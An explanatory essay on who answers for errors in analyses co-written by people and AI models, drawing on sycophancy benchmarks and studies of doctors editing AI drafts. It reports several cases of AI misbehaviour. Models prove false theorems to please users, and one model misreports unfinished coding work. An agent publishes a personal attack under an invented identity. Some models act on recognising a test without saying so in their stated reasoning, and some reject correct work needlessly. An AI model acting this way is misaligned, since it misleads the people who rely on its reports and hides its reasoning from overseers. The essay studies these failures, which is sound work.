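# Who is responsible for errors in reasoning written jointly by people and AI

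## What does it mean to be responsible for an error in a co-written analysis?

A *co-written analysis* is any argument or report that a person and a language model produce together through prompting, drafting and editing, such as a policy brief, a legal memo or a research paper. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that generates text in reply to written instructions. Someone who asks who is responsible for an error in a co-written analysis may want to know who introduced it, who should have noticed it, whom to blame, who has to pay, or who has to explain and correct it. These questions often have different answers, and much confusion comes from treating the answer to one as the answer to all of them.

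### How people and models produce an analysis together

The work usually has five steps. Someone sets the task and writes the prompt. The model writes a draft. A person, the *editor*, cuts, corrects and approves the draft before anyone signs or sends it. *Reviewers*, who may be people or models, check finished work that they did not write. Then somebody signs it, often on behalf of an institution. One analyst may prompt, edit and sign, and the steps can repeat, since an editor who dislikes a paragraph can prompt again.

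Drafting has changed more than any other step in writing. In *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) start from an older psychological account in which a writer moves constantly among planning, writing and reviewing. They argue that a person using a language model instead plans, delegates and reviews, and so becomes an editorial decision-maker. This matters for errors because people do much of their revising while they compose. Someone who has to write out the fourth step of an argument has a fair chance of noticing that the third does not support it. A writer who delegates that work may never hold the reasoning in mind, which makes it hard to check. Yukita and colleagues point to an experiment in which students who wrote essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them, and many could not recall their topic a few weeks later.

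The *origin* of an error is the step at which it entered the work, and an *escape* is the failure of a later check to stop it. For example, a city might ask an analyst whether a job-training scheme works, and the analyst might use an AI model to draft the report. The draft compares people who finished the course with people who never enrolled, and concludes that the course raised earnings. An editor tightens the prose, a colleague checks the figures, and the director signs the report. The error originated in the draft and escaped three times. If the prompt had asked for "a report on how much the scheme raised earnings", the origin would be less clear, because the prompt would already have implied that earnings rose. An investigator might then try a replay test, rerunning the work with one contribution changed to see whether the error disappears.

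### Flawed reasoning and factual slips

The training report need not contain any false statements. The people who finished the course may really have earned more. The error is an invalid inference from those figures to the conclusion, since people who finish courses may differ from people who never start them. Other reasoning flaws include relying on a hidden assumption and testing the wrong property, as when an evaluator measures how much trainees liked the course but reports on whether it helped them. A factual slip is a simpler error, in which a statement fails to match something outside the text, such as a wrong date or a reference to an article that doesn't exist.

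In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) divide an empirical paper into its method, its results, the conclusions drawn from the results, and the overall finding. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. A conclusion is sound if its results are sound and jointly support it, and a finding is sound if its conclusions are sound and jointly support it. Every number in a paper can therefore be right while the reasoning fails, most commonly because the finding claims more than the conclusions justify. Dycke and Gurevych also treat soundness and convincingness as independent, so anyone who judges a draft by how well it reads may miss faulty reasoning. A model's wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream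 Trajectory* (2026) notes, and the model's confidence in an answer doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

A checker who doubts that a reference exists can look it up. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) offers a repeatable procedure for doing this in student dissertations, and someone with little knowledge of the subject could do much of the work. Inferences can't be looked up this way, so the checker has to rebuild the argument and think of what is missing from it, such as a rival explanation or a comparison that nobody made. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every link works, but the central causal claim merely repeats a secondary author and ignores the counterevidence in the primary sources. A fact-checker doing the job properly would pass that report.

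Some flaws are barely visible in the finished text. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for methodological faults, such as selective reporting, in research that automated systems had carried out and written up. The model answered a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time when given only the final paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

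Even so, factual slips are not easy to catch in practice. Even references that are simple to check can go unchecked. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 AI-generated false citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025, and two-thirds of them were invented outright. Other slips take more work to find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers to measure how often twelve automated reviewers would find them. On the astrophysics papers, the best system for mathematics caught 76% of the mathematical errors, while the best system for citations caught only 47% of the misrepresented sources. To discover that a paper misrepresents a real source, a reviewer has to open the source, and only one of the twelve systems always did. So how hard an error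 is to catch depends on what the checker must do to expose it, and reasoning flaws tend to be hard because the checker has to redo the reasoning.

### The senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several ordinary meanings, and its meaning changes from one sentence to the next in a story the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told in 1968 about a drunken sea captain. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces the story. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible.

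*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list of senses of responsibility to AI systems and attaches conditions to each sense. Accountability needs a separate entry. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition of it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a readership, to which the actor owes an explanation.

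| Sense | What has to be true of the party |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. It need not be the main cause. |
| Role responsibility | Its position carries a task or a duty, such as checking the statistics before release. |
| Moral blame | It was a cause, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. |
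| Legal liability | A legal rule attaches a penalty or a duty to compensate. In negligence, the party owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. |
| Accountability | It must explain and justify its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For a written analysis, it must also correct the work. |

Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for blame or liability. But it is doubtful that liability requires causation, because under vicarious liability, which they also describe, an employer who did nothing wrong pays for an employee's wrongdoing.

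Accountability is also distinct from blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that a person who owes an answer can offer a justification, denying that anything was wrong, or an excuse, admitting the wrong but showing why blame would be unfair. The person can be blamed only if both fail. The director who signed the training report owes the city an account as soon as someone finds the flaw, before anyone has worked out whether she did anything wrong.

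### Camargo's division by zero

Camargo (2026) gives a simple hypothetical case in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*. A developer asks a model to implement a feature, and the model writes code containing 1/0, a division by zero. The developer reads the change without much attention and approves it. The program later fails at that expression, and a student cannot enrol.

Camargo states plainly that the model wrote the expression. The developer may have chosen the goal and guided the revisions, but reviewing a line does not change who produced it. This settles where the error originated but leaves nearly every other question about it open.

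Causal responsibility extends beyond the origin of the error. The expression, the approval, and a release process without a test that ran the enrolment path all contributed to the failure. One could trace the causes further back, to the company that trained the model and the people who wrote its training data. Camargo accepts that these are part of the causal history but denies that everyone in that history is responsible, because responsibility requires a relevant contribution, an applicable duty, and evidence connecting the two.

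The duties belonged to people and to an organisation. The developer's job was to review the change. Somebody else, perhaps a quality engineer, may have had to decide which tests a change must pass. The model had a task, and according to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can have only tasks, not duties.

On the facts as given, the developer is mainly to blame, because they could have read the change properly and could have foreseen the risk of not doing so. But if a manager had required the developer to approve three hundred changes a day, careful reading would have been impossible. Under Porter and colleagues' criteria, a role responsibility should be practically achievable, so the manager who set the quota would be the better candidate for blame.

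It might be that neither of them is legally liable. If the student has a claim, the more likely defendant is the organisation that runs the enrolment service, either because it broke a contract or because an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence. The student may have no claim, since negligence law compensates only certain kinds of harm and an afternoon's delay may not be one of them. The organisation is still accountable because it owed the student a working service, and it has to restore that service and explain the failure even if every employee did a decent job.

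Programmers seem to treat accountability for code as separate from a sense of ownership. Camargo cites a study of 30 participants by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. A larger AI contribution weakened participants' sense that the code was theirs, but their willingness to accept accountability for working systems stayed comparatively stable.

The division by zero in the example is easier to notice than the errors in most co-written analyses, because it stops the program and everyone knows there is something to investigate. The bad inference in the training report causes no such failure, so the city may fund the scheme for years, and no one may ever ask who must answer for the report.

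### Why the model cannot answer for the error

If asked about the 1/0, a current model will probably explain the mistake, apologise and supply a corrected line within seconds. This resembles much of what accountability demands, except that the model faces no consequences. As Nguyen and colleagues observe, nobody can sue or imprison a model, and it cannot feel remorse. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that the explanation itself already falls short, because a model does not endorse its outputs as commitments. It may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, and neither statement binds it. Porter and colleagues give a different reason, that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do.

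The legal obstacle to holding AI responsible is the firmest today, but also the easiest to imagine changing, since companies are already legal persons even though nobody thinks they feel remorse. The philosophical obstacles depend on disputed views about agency and choice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) avoids that dispute by treating answerability as a status that human practice confers, regardless of a system's capacities. On this view, a model would not become answerable just by becoming more capable. Ordinary people's attitudes are mixed. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants blamed AI systems and humans to similar degrees but assigned humans more authority and obligation.

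If we conclude only that the model cannot be held responsible, the student and the city may have nobody to turn to. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that it arises with AI agents because the law cannot hold the machine responsible, and the people around it did not fully control or foresee what it would do.

Baum and colleagues have the best reply. The gap appears only if people answer solely for what they could foresee or control when they acted. The philosopher David Shoemaker defends a condition of that kind. He holds that a person must have had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against the conduct. Baum and colleagues say it is enough to have had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. Whoever hands the drafting to a model has that chance, because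 she decides what to delegate and what checks to run. She must therefore answer even for an error she could not have predicted, though her answer may fully excuse her.

They also reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that a larger share for one party leaves less for the rest. The person who gives poor instructions is responsible for them, the overseer for careless inspection, and the provider for a system's failure to follow sound instructions. Two of these parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Their example is an assistant that handles dozens of messages an hour, too many for anyone to watch. The argument is stronger for a co-written analysis, because the editor can read the whole draft before it goes out.

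Someone can owe an answer for an error even when nobody knows who they are. Nguyen and colleagues describe an AI agent, running on the open-source system OpenClaw, that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after the maintainer's project rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. By the reasoning of Baum and colleagues, the operator owed an answer that whole time. A signature on an analysis identifies someone to ask. It is less useful if the signer had no authority to stop the work, or if the analysis contains an unowned judgment, meaning a claim that AI shaped and that no person or institution is prepared to defend. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) is about such claims.

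## When does a flaw start with the prompt, and when with the model?

The bad comparison in the training report first appeared in the model's draft. But if the prompt already implied that earnings rose, the model could have been right only by contradicting the prompt, which language models do less often than they should. Researchers call this tendency to go along with what a user says or seems to want *sycophancy*. A bad draft may therefore reflect a bad prompt, a weakness in the model, or both.

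### How a prompt spoils an argument

The simplest flaw that starts with the prompt is an unfounded premise. An analyst writes "Explain why the scheme raised earnings by 12%" when nobody has shown that it raised them at all. The model can then supply several sensible mechanisms for an effect that may not exist.

A leading hint reveals which answer the user would like, even if it contains nothing false, as in "The director hopes to renew the scheme. Does the evidence support her?"

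Sometimes the user leaves out a constraint that the task depends on. If a training scheme admitted only people who already had a job offer, and the analyst forgets to mention this, the model may compare trainees with everyone else and report a large, meaningless difference.

A goal can change during a long conversation. An analyst might start by asking for a neutral assessment, twenty messages later ask for a paragraph to persuade the finance committee, and finally tell the model to combine everything into a report. Each request is reasonable, but the resulting report presents advocacy as an assessment.

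Users write flawed prompts fairly often. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, sampled 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and had GPT-5.4 classify them. In 22.6% of the conversations, the user didn't make a clear, cooperative request, most often because they left out details. That figure includes rudeness and irrelevant information, so the share of prompts that would mislead a model is probably smaller.

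To test how much each flaw hurts performance, Yang and colleagues wrote 234 tasks in which a model must use software tools for a user, in areas such as travel and finance. Each task had one clear version and six flawed ones. The table shows the success rates of two leading models from early 2026 on the clear version and the four flawed versions closest to the cases above.

| Version of the request | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
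|---|---|---|
| Clear | 44.0% | 44.9% |
| Missing details | 24.8% | 28.6% |
| Invented details | 35.5% | 32.1% |
| Contradictory constraints | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Switching goals | 41.5% | 37.2% |

Missing details did by far the most harm. But the model could have inferred many of them from the context or asked for them, so part of the harm was the model's fault. Switching goals had a small effect, but the conversations averaged fewer than two user messages, so the test measured how models cope with an interruption. The effect may be larger when an analyst's aims drift over an entire afternoon.

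Leading hints are easier to study where the right answer is certain. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) used 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up many bridges and roofs. They gave thirteen models a correct solution along with a message from a student who insisted it was wrong. The student claimed friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and added, "Please don't just tell me my work looks right."

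The best recent models mostly confirmed the student's correct work despite the pressure. Gemini 4 Argon did so 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 78.0% of the time, even though it had solved 95.5% of the problems when working alone. On problems they had solved themselves, models wrongly rejected the student's solution between 1.6% and 50.0% of the time. So a model can solve a problem and still reject a correct solution to it under pressure. But the student also supplied false evidence, and a human tutor who heard that the answer key disagreed might also have wavered.

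The exact wording of a hint can greatly affect how sycophantic a model is. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text, and varies how the user suggests a wrong answer. GPT-5.4-Mini's sycophancy rate was 79% for hints labelled "statement" and 18% for hints labelled "conviction". Few users would think this difference important when typing a prompt.

### What models do with false theorems

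Mathematics offers the cleanest test of false premises, because a false theorem has no valid proof. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from 2025 high-school competitions. GPT-5-mini used the known solutions to turn them into false but plausible theorems. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the wording and discarded any that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 504. In one case, the true theorem is that every polynomial of a certain kind has a nonreal root, and the altered problem is to prove that it has none.

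Ten models received the false theorems without any warning. A panel of three GPT-5-mini calls sorted the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time. A response counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and produced a supposed proof. GPT-5 did this least often, in 29.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, in 70.2%.

Some of this is due to lack of ability. On the proof problems, GPT-5 offered false proofs for 47.7% of the altered theorems whose true versions it couldn't prove. But it also did so for 21.5% of those whose true versions it could prove, and lack of ability is a poor explanation for those cases.

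Petrov and colleagues also edited some conversations so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, and sycophancy rates rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points. This is a problem for co-written work, where the conversation soon fills with the model's own earlier claims. An error in the first draft can become a premise of the second even if the user never stated it.

None of the remedies tested solved the problem. Telling the model to check the statement before proving it worked best for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by about 34 points. The rate for Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 55.6% to 43.1% when it repeatedly checked and revised its own answer, but only to 51.0% after extra training on examples of good behaviour. Picking answers by the model's reported confidence barely helped.

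Most of the gain from the instruction to check, the best of these results, came from responses in which the model proved the true theorem without telling the user that the requested one was false. The benchmark reasonably counts these responses as non-sycophantic, since the proof may be fine. But an analyst who received such a proof might well paste it under the original claim. The finished document would then contain a false statement followed by a valid argument for a different one.

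The same research group has since built a harder test, BrokenArXiv, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes. It takes results from the abstracts of research papers posted between February and April 2026 and alters them to make them false. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 71.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 managed 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%. (These scores run in the opposite direction from BrokenMath's, so higher is better.)

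Research results are much harder to refute than competition problems, so the difference between the two tests doesn't show that models got worse. A comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is more informative, because they scored 95.2% and 98.2% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad but were 34 points apart on the false research claims. A model can evidently be good at proving true theorems without being good at rejecting false ones, and rejection rates can improve a lot from one release to the next.

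*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models on a standard set of easily refuted false premises and found acceptance rates at or near zero. False premises that take work to refute are more dangerous, and in a policy report they will often be the ones that matter.

### How a model goes wrong under a sound prompt

Other flaws appear even when the prompt is fine. The most basic is an invalid step. The problems in the USA Math Olympiad are clearly worded and have correct solutions, yet Claude Opus 4.6 earned only 47.0% of the marks in 2026. GPT-5.5 earned 98.2%, so the best models now rarely make errors at this level.

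According to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 100% on AIME 2026, a school competition that checks only the final answer. On research-level problems in theoretical computer science, their proof coverage over five runs was 18.1% and 4.5%, even though each run allowed ten rounds of discussion with a verifier. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as in what they measure, and a missing proof is not a reasoning error if the model admits it has none. Still, correct final answers are weak evidence that the reasoning behind them is valid. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reviews work showing that models sometimes reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, and describes fluent, plausible but wrong mathematics as their main way of failing.

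A second kind of flaw is unfinished work that the model presents as complete. For example, an analyst asks for a review of forty studies, the model reads twelve, and the draft begins "Across the forty studies reviewed". An editor who looks only at the draft has no reason to suspect that the model skipped the other twenty-eight.

Dishonest summaries of work seem to have become much rarer in programming. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from the *System Card* (2026) published by Anthropic, the models' developer. The same rate may not hold for prose, which has no test suite to reveal that part of the work is missing.

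A model can also stop too early without misreporting anything. Apostolakis and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 14% of the truss problems wrong when working alone, and that in those cases it usually stopped reasoning well before its output limit. They suspect it treated those problems as routine. They also cite work in which models given mechanics problems with no solution sometimes identified the flaw but reported the problem as solved anyway.

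The third flaw is a mismatch between the reasoning a model states and the way it reached its answer. For example, a model might settle on an answer because the user seems to want it, then write an argument that never mentions the user's wishes. Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and readers naturally take this text as an account of how the model reached it.

The written reasoning alone can't show how often this happens. The nearest figure comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports that Anthropic examined readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the readouts linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The 43% includes any transcripts where the written reasoning mentioned that recognition,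 so it is an upper limit on how often this influence was detected but unstated, and the true number could be far lower.

A leading hint in the prompt generally seems to change a model's reasoning along with its answer, so an editor looking for a gap between the two would see a coherent argument and no trace of the hint. *Talked Out of the Truth* scores reasoning and answers separately, and GPT-5.4-Mini's rates for the two were within two points of each other on every dataset. Similar totals can still hide mismatches in individual cases.

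### Misreading the specification

A system for classifying errors ought to help tell these cases apart. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, they gave a language model the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. This language model listed what a correct solution required, checked the wrong answer against the list, and picked out the first major error, on the grounds that later mistakes usually follow from it. The method then grouped these errors into 17 categories.

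Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by "Missing Required Element", where the response leaves out something the user asked for. "Specification Misinterpretation" was fifth and "Incomplete Reasoning" tenth, just ahead of factual errors. These rankings depend on the choice of datasets, so an office that mostly writes policy briefs might see a different order.

A model has misread a specification only if the specification was reasonably clear; if not, the flaw starts with the prompt. Say the analyst asks the model to compare trainees with "similar people". She means people with similar earnings before the course, but the model matches on age and sex. If the earlier messages made her meaning plain, the model misread them. Otherwise, both readings were fair, and the fault is hers for not saying which she wanted, though the model could have asked.

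Benchmarks can mostly avoid this problem because a reference answer fixes what the question meant, but an analyst's prompt has no reference answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that some benchmark questions are ambiguous or wrong, yet all 17 categories in their scheme describe faults in the response. Anyone who applied the scheme to real office work would record bad prompts as model failures.

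### Is a false premise the user's error?

A user who supplies a false premise can seem responsible for the resulting error, because the user usually knows the subject and decides what question to ask. On this view, if the model reasons validly from what the user told it, the only mistake in the report is the user's.

I think a competent collaborator would have objected to the flaw in many cases, but it depends on what the collaborator could have known. A statistician whom the city asked to explain a 12% rise in earnings would want to know where the 12% came from, and with the raw data would see that there was no proper comparison group. But if the analyst had typed 4,000 trainees instead of 400, and nothing else in the files gave the right number, nobody could expect the statistician to notice.

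The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A false premise in the prompt originates with the user, and a model that lets it pass has failed as a check, so its silence is an escape. Often the model also adds an error of its own. A false theorem has no valid proof, so a model that claims to have one must have added an invalid step, and that step originates in the draft. The same is true when a prompt demands a conclusion the data can't support. The analyst who asked how much the scheme raised earnings assumed too much, and the model then made a separate error by using a bad comparison to give her a number. The error is the user's alone only if the model reasoned validly from the premise and had no good grounds to doubt it.

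A good collaborator must accept true statements as well as object to false ones. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model to judge whether mathematical statements were true, then tested it on 200 true statements and 200 false ones. The trained model rejected 79% of the false statements, but it also rejected 51.5% of the true ones, up from 38.5% before training. It would have looked good on a test with only false statements. Larger models may face a milder version of this trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to needlessly discouraging replies.

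An investigator can start to separate the two faults by rerunning the task in neutral wording, such as "Did the scheme raise earnings, and can these data show it?" If the bad comparison disappears, the original wording helped to cause it. If it keeps coming back, the model would probably have made the mistake anyway. Each version needs several runs because a model's output varies. In their truss study, Apostolakis and colleagues never asked about correct work in neutral terms, so they can't say how many of the wrong rejections were due to the student's insistence.

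The investigator can also give the model the premise by itself in a new conversation. If the model spots the problem there but missed it in the original task, it was able to detect the flaw, which points to sycophancy. If it misses the problem both times, it probably lacked the ability, and the better question is why anyone relied on it for this task. The investigator can also test the model on a sound study of a scheme that did raise earnings. If it objects to that study too, it is objecting whether or not there is a flaw.

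The best evidence about a suspected misreading is how others understand the same words. The investigator can give the full prompt, including the earlier messages, to several other models and a few colleagues who don't know what the analyst meant. If nearly all of them match on earlier earnings, the first model misread a clear request. If they split between earnings and age, the request was ambiguous, and further testing of the model won't show that it misread anything.

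## What do people correct, and what do they miss, when they edit an AI draft?

The editor gets the first chance to catch an error that the prompt or the model introduced into a draft. Most research on how well editors do this comes from medicine, where doctors already edit AI drafts in large numbers and a draft can often be shown to be wrong.

### Four faulty messages to patients

Many patients can write to their doctor through an online portal, and some health systems now have an AI model draft the doctor's reply. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 fictitious messages, editing the AI's draft before sending it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors.

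Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists errors in four AI-drafted messages. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

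PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and that the average physician missed 66.6% of them. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis, and together these figures imply that about 13 missed each of the other three. Only one physician caught all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. That is seven to nine people per draft, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft.

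Afterwards, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted them. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error. Biro and colleagues suggest that this reliability was part of the problem, because people grow less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. A physician who has just read several good drafts has little reason to expect a serious error in the next one, such as ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug.

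The drug name was a factual error, while the ketoacidosis draft contained a reasoning error, because the model drew the wrong conclusion from the child's symptoms. The physicians missed both at similar rates, and with only 20 people, the difference between 13 and 15 misses is too small to show which was harder to catch. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain either result. Medical Economics mentions another possible explanation: once an answer seems plausible, people find it harder to think of alternatives, which psychologists call functional fixedness.

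All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves.

### The invented splint and a fair human baseline

Editors did much better in a Seoul hospital. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency physicians to write discharge notes, which record what the hospital did for a patient and what should happen next, for 50 past cases. The physicians first wrote all the notes by hand. After an hour's break, they did the same cases again by editing drafts from a small model that the researchers had trained on the hospital's records.

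An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

One error and six people are too few to show how often doctors catch invented details. These physicians also had an advantage over those in the portal experiment, because they had recently written up the same patient themselves from a record that contained no splint. An editor who first learns about a case from the AI's draft can't compare the draft with their own memory of the record.

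The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues then checked the 36 notes the six physicians had written by hand for those cases and found that 21 (58%) left out the same item. They concluded that the missing items were probably minor.

This comparison is valuable because it judges the AI draft against the notes doctors actually write instead of a perfect note. If most doctors leave an item out when working by hand, its absence from a draft is poor evidence that the AI made the note worse. But the 58% describes what doctors normally do, and busy doctors can all leave out something important. The audit also started from the model's omissions, so it doesn't show how often the doctors left out things that the model included.

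In the other 15 handwritten notes, the physician had included the item. Song and colleagues don't report whether those physicians put it back when they edited the draft. If the physicians didn't, the draft made their notes worse, even if the item was minor.

Editors probably often fail to restore what a draft leaves out. In *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that an editor can correct a wrong statement by reading it, but has to notice an omission without any text as a prompt. The missing comparison group in the training report is an omission of this kind.

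In the same review, direct comparisons showed that AI models left out less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant or invented material. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) provides a different baseline. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

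The answers written from scratch scored worst on accuracy, completeness and safety. Raters considered 14 of them harmful, compared with seven that surgeons had edited directly and five that they had revised through instructions. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, about a quarter the length of the others, which helps explain their low scores for completeness. Still, a process that lets some of the AI's errors through can produce fewer bad answers than one without AI. This matters when judging an editor who relied on a draft, because the editor might have written a worse answer without it.

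### What editors change and what they let stand

When the surgeons in India could edit the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144 answers. Across both ways of editing, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, and nine changes to wording or structure. The surgeons complained most about length.

Some of the corrections mattered. When asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, the model had answered no, and one surgeon changed this to yes. Another surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice that they could do so after one, explaining that it was "not completely wrong".

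That surgeon saw the difference and decided it wasn't worth an edit. An investigator who later compares the draft with the final text can't tell his decision from a failure to notice, but the difference matters for blame. He could defend the one-week advice as acceptable practice, but if it turned out to be harmful, he couldn't say he had missed it.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, studied edits made during ordinary work at a Californian medical centre, where software listened to consultations and drafted the notes. They took 200 notes that 73 clinicians had edited and sorted 713 edited passages by what had changed. The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

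| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Ordinary words for medical terms, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| How certain a statement sounds | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

Clinicians mostly changed clinical details, such as a dose or the name of a test. They rarely changed how certain a claim was, as when they turned "due to" into "likely due to". These edits are closest to the flaw in the training report, because they concern whether the evidence supports the claim. They may have been rare because the drafts contained few overstated claims or because the clinicians rarely noticed them.

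Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, and they sampled only notes that somebody had edited. Their figures therefore show what clinicians change when they edit a note, but not what share of errors they miss.

Any study that relies on real edits has a version of this problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 patient portal conversations. In one, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

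The physician did an excellent job of editing by noticing that the draft had left out pregnancy. The draft gave a plausible explanation too early, much like the one that attributed symptoms of ketoacidosis to a stomach virus. But researchers can find this case only because the physician changed the text. A physician who never thought of pregnancy would have sent the draft unchanged, and in the records it would have looked like a draft that needed no editing.

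Editors also have a practical reason to change little. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, guesses that AI drafts won't bring substantial benefits until physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. If he is right, the drafts save enough time to justify using them only when editing is light, and a manager counting on those savings may not want an editor to reconsider every conclusion.

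### Do people edit AI text less than human text?

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They took 45 papers from leading computer science conferences and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each. They then gave 300 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to improve, along with extracts from the papers. The analysis covers 297 people because three participants gave malformed responses.

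Participants were split into four groups by whether they received the original human abstracts or the AI versions, and whether they were told the source. The researchers picked one of each participant's edited abstracts at random and paid a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it, so participants had a reason to edit carefully.

The researchers measured editing by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the supplied abstract into the edited one. The averages were as follows.

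| Abstract | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 |
| AI-generated | 245 | 211 |

Participants who didn't know the source changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human-written ones. They also found the AI abstracts more readable, and people edited less when they found an abstract readable. Participants with doctorates, by contrast, made larger edits to the AI text, possibly because they were better at noticing problems despite its fluency.

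People edited the human-written abstracts a fifth less when they knew a person had written them. Hazra and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to rewrite what they know is another person's work. Editing of the AI-written abstracts also fell, by 14%, but that could easily be chance, and so could the remaining difference in how much people edited the two kinds of abstract. Labelling an abstract as AI-written didn't make people edit it more, which is discouraging for organisations that hope such labels will make editors more careful.

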